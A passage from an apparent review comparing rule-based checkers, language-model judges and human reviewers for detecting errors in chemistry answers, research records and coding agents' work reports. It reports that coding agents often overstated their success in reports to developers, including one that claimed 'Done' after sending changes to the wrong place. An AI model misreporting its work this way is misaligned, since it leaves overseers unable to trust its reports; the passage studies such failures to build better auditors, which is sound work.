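The detectors did raise false alarms in ordinary use. One, designed for tables that group patients by exposure, wrongly flagged a study that grouped them by outcome. Another flags claims about future health in studies that examined people only once. It correctly caught such wording in a manuscript on obesity and diabetes, but it also flagged Nam and colleagues' own paper, which only discusses such claims as examples. The first author, the toolkit's main developer, judged which flags were genuine.

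### Real errors in chemistry

A test on naturally occurring errors shows a more even contest. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, gave four language models 528 prompts about molecules and crystals. They compared four ways of detecting wrong answers:

- **Rules:** a program extracts the stated value and compares it with a database.
- **Judge:** a language model assesses the claim without any tools.
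- **Sampling:** a program flags the claim if eight answers to the same prompt disagree.
- **Semantic entropy:** this is similar to sampling, but it first groups answers with the same meaning.

Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Method | Molecular formula | Formation energy | Crystal symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 51%, 92% | 55%, 31% | 20%, 69% |
| Judge | 86%, 71% | 53%, 53% | 67%, 38% |
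| Sampling | 40%, 85% | 36%, 67% | 17%, 17% |
| Semantic entropy | 31%, 93% | 51%, 57% | 27%, 20% |

For every 100 wrong formulas, the rules find 92 and raise about 88 false alarms, while the judge finds 71 and raises about 12. The rules suit an automatic system that can look up the correct formula after each flag, since a false alarm then does little harm. A person who has to examine every flag might prefer the judge. For formation energy (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements), the judge finds many more errors than the rules do, with almost the same precision.

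The judge had to work from memory, while the rules used the database, so the comparison doesn't show how a judge with database access would perform.

The rules also work only if the program can extract a value from the answer. It did so for 80% of the answers about formulas but only 54% of those about crystal symmetry. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave wrong formulas half the time. The rules caught almost none of these errors during generation because the model wrote the formulas with special subscript characters that the program couldn't read.

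Even when the program can read a value, it may compare it with the wrong reference. When it checked band gaps, an electrical property of materials, 107 of its 116 flags were false. The database held computed gaps, which are 1 to 2 electronvolts lower than measured ones, and the models had correctly given measured values. Accepting either kind of value removed these false alarms.

### Structured and unstructured research records

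A language-model auditor also depends on how easily it can find the evidence. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent* with their own research agent and two others, the AI scientist Kosmos and a general coding agent. All three had worked on classifying stars whose brightness varies.

DiscoveryAgent saves a checkpoint after each query, groups the checkpoints by research round, and keeps the code under version control. Kosmos left 50 separate bundles of notebooks and files, and the coding agent left a single working folder without this organisation.

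Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each agent's final report and corrupted 25 of them, for instance by inflating a score or deleting a stated limitation. They repeated this with five different selections for each agent. GPT-5.6-Sol then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

The auditor averaged an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record and scored lower with the other two agents' records. Two weaker auditor models trailed it by more on those records than on DiscoveryAgent's. With the reports alone, F1 was 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.667, so these low scores probably reflect many "uncertain" verdicts, which counted as misses.

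The errors the auditor missed show why organisation matters. One corruption changed the share of stars with data in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7% in a Kosmos claim. Only three of six audits caught it, because the dataset summary only pointed to another file containing the true figure. Another corruption removed a warning in the coding agent's report that the agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate its model. All three audits missed this, because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

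The three agents had done different research and made different claims, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of structure. A better test would give the auditor the same research in two formats. Half the claims were also corrupted, which makes high precision easier to achieve. If precision and recall were both 0.965, the auditor would wrongly flag 3.5% of uncorrupted claims. At those rates, precision would fall to about 75% if 10% of claims were unsupported, and to about 36% if 2% were.

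In a small study closer to how an editor would use the tool, eight people had an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. Reviewers in the second group found 3.50 planted errors on average, compared with 0.25 in the first. Of the second group's 33 reported findings, 14 matched a planted error, compared with one of 21 for the first group. Some of the other findings may also have been real errors, so these shares don't measure precision. The study also didn't test the audit agent and the checkpoints separately, so it's unclear how much each helped.

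### Real errors in work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured both recall and false alarms using naturally occurring errors. They studied the reports that coding agents write for software developers after a task. Like scientific papers, these reports contain claims about what was done and whether it worked.

Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. In one such case, the agent had passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place. The researchers used the analysis to list 11 error types, which became the basis for an auditor called FaithDetector. The auditor is a language model, GPT-6 Astra, rather than a set of fixed rules. It is instructed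 to compare each checkable claim with the earlier record and look for errors of these types.

The baseline was the same model with access to the same record and the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods examined separately sampled reports. One researcher had labelled the claims and another had verified the labels. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts below follow from the published rates:

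| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |
| Recall | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.2% | 4.2% |

FaithDetector found more errors than the baseline and raised fewer false alarms, so its advantage doesn't come from flagging more freely. For example, it detected that a page described as having "infinite scroll" had a "Load more" button, which the baseline missed. One of its false alarms concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The file was absent before the command ran, and the command succeeded, but FaithDetector still raised an alarm because no separate check had confirmed that the file existed.

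The comparison doesn't show how much the list of error types contributed, because FaithDetector also had instructions to go through the claims one by one. The comparison also excluded claims whose truth the annotators couldn't determine, which are probably harder for an auditor too. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector.

About 21% of the claims in this test were unfaithful. If only 2% were unfaithful, FaithDetector's precision would drop from 91% to about 44% with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

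### Combining rules, models and people

Rules and language models fail for different reasons, so a natural design gives each the work it does best:

1. Fixed rules check every claim that someone has already bound to specific values, and return the evidence for each violation.
2. A language model reads the claims that the rules can't reach. It also checks whether each binding matches its sentence.
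3. A person decides the cases where the two disagree or the model is unsure.

Where both methods check the same claim, the audit also needs a policy for combining their flags. Suppose each has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, their mistakes are independent, and 2% of claims are unsupported:

| Policy | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method alone | 90% | 5% | 27% |
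| Flag if either method does | 99% | 9.75% | 17% |
| Flag only if both do | 81% | 0.25% | 87% |

In practice, fixed rules and language-model auditors rarely make mistakes independently. For example, if a log labels a validation error as a test error, both may accept the wrong label.

Sending disagreements to people also creates a lot of work. In this example, they would have to check about 97 of 1,000 claims to find only about four that are unsupported. A reviewer with little time should start with the claims that both methods flagged, because about 16 of those roughly 19 claims would be unsupported.

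There is some evidence that agreement between methods is informative. In the study of misattributed numbers, 51 of the 52 numbers that both a rule-based checker and a language model accepted were traceable.

Polat and colleagues combined the two methods by running the sampling method on formation energies that the rules had let pass and telling the model to answer again after a flag. Where the program could extract a value, recall during generation rose from 19% to about 94%, but the final answers were no more accurate. For one model, the sampling method flagged 94% of all answers and 94% of the correct ones, so it did no better than flagging at random. The rules could supply the correct value from the database, but the sampling method could only flag an answer as doubtful. Only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model tried again.

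The clinical test can't show whether combining rules with a language model helps, because the rules alone found all 27 planted defects. None of the four comparisons tested the full sequence of rules, model and person on real errors in scientific papers, or measured how much reviewer time it would save. Nam and colleagues plan a study closer to this, in which independent reviewers will classify each flag as a real defect, a false alarm or a warning that needs no action. The study will also compare how quickly defects are found, and how completely people repair them, with and without the detectors.
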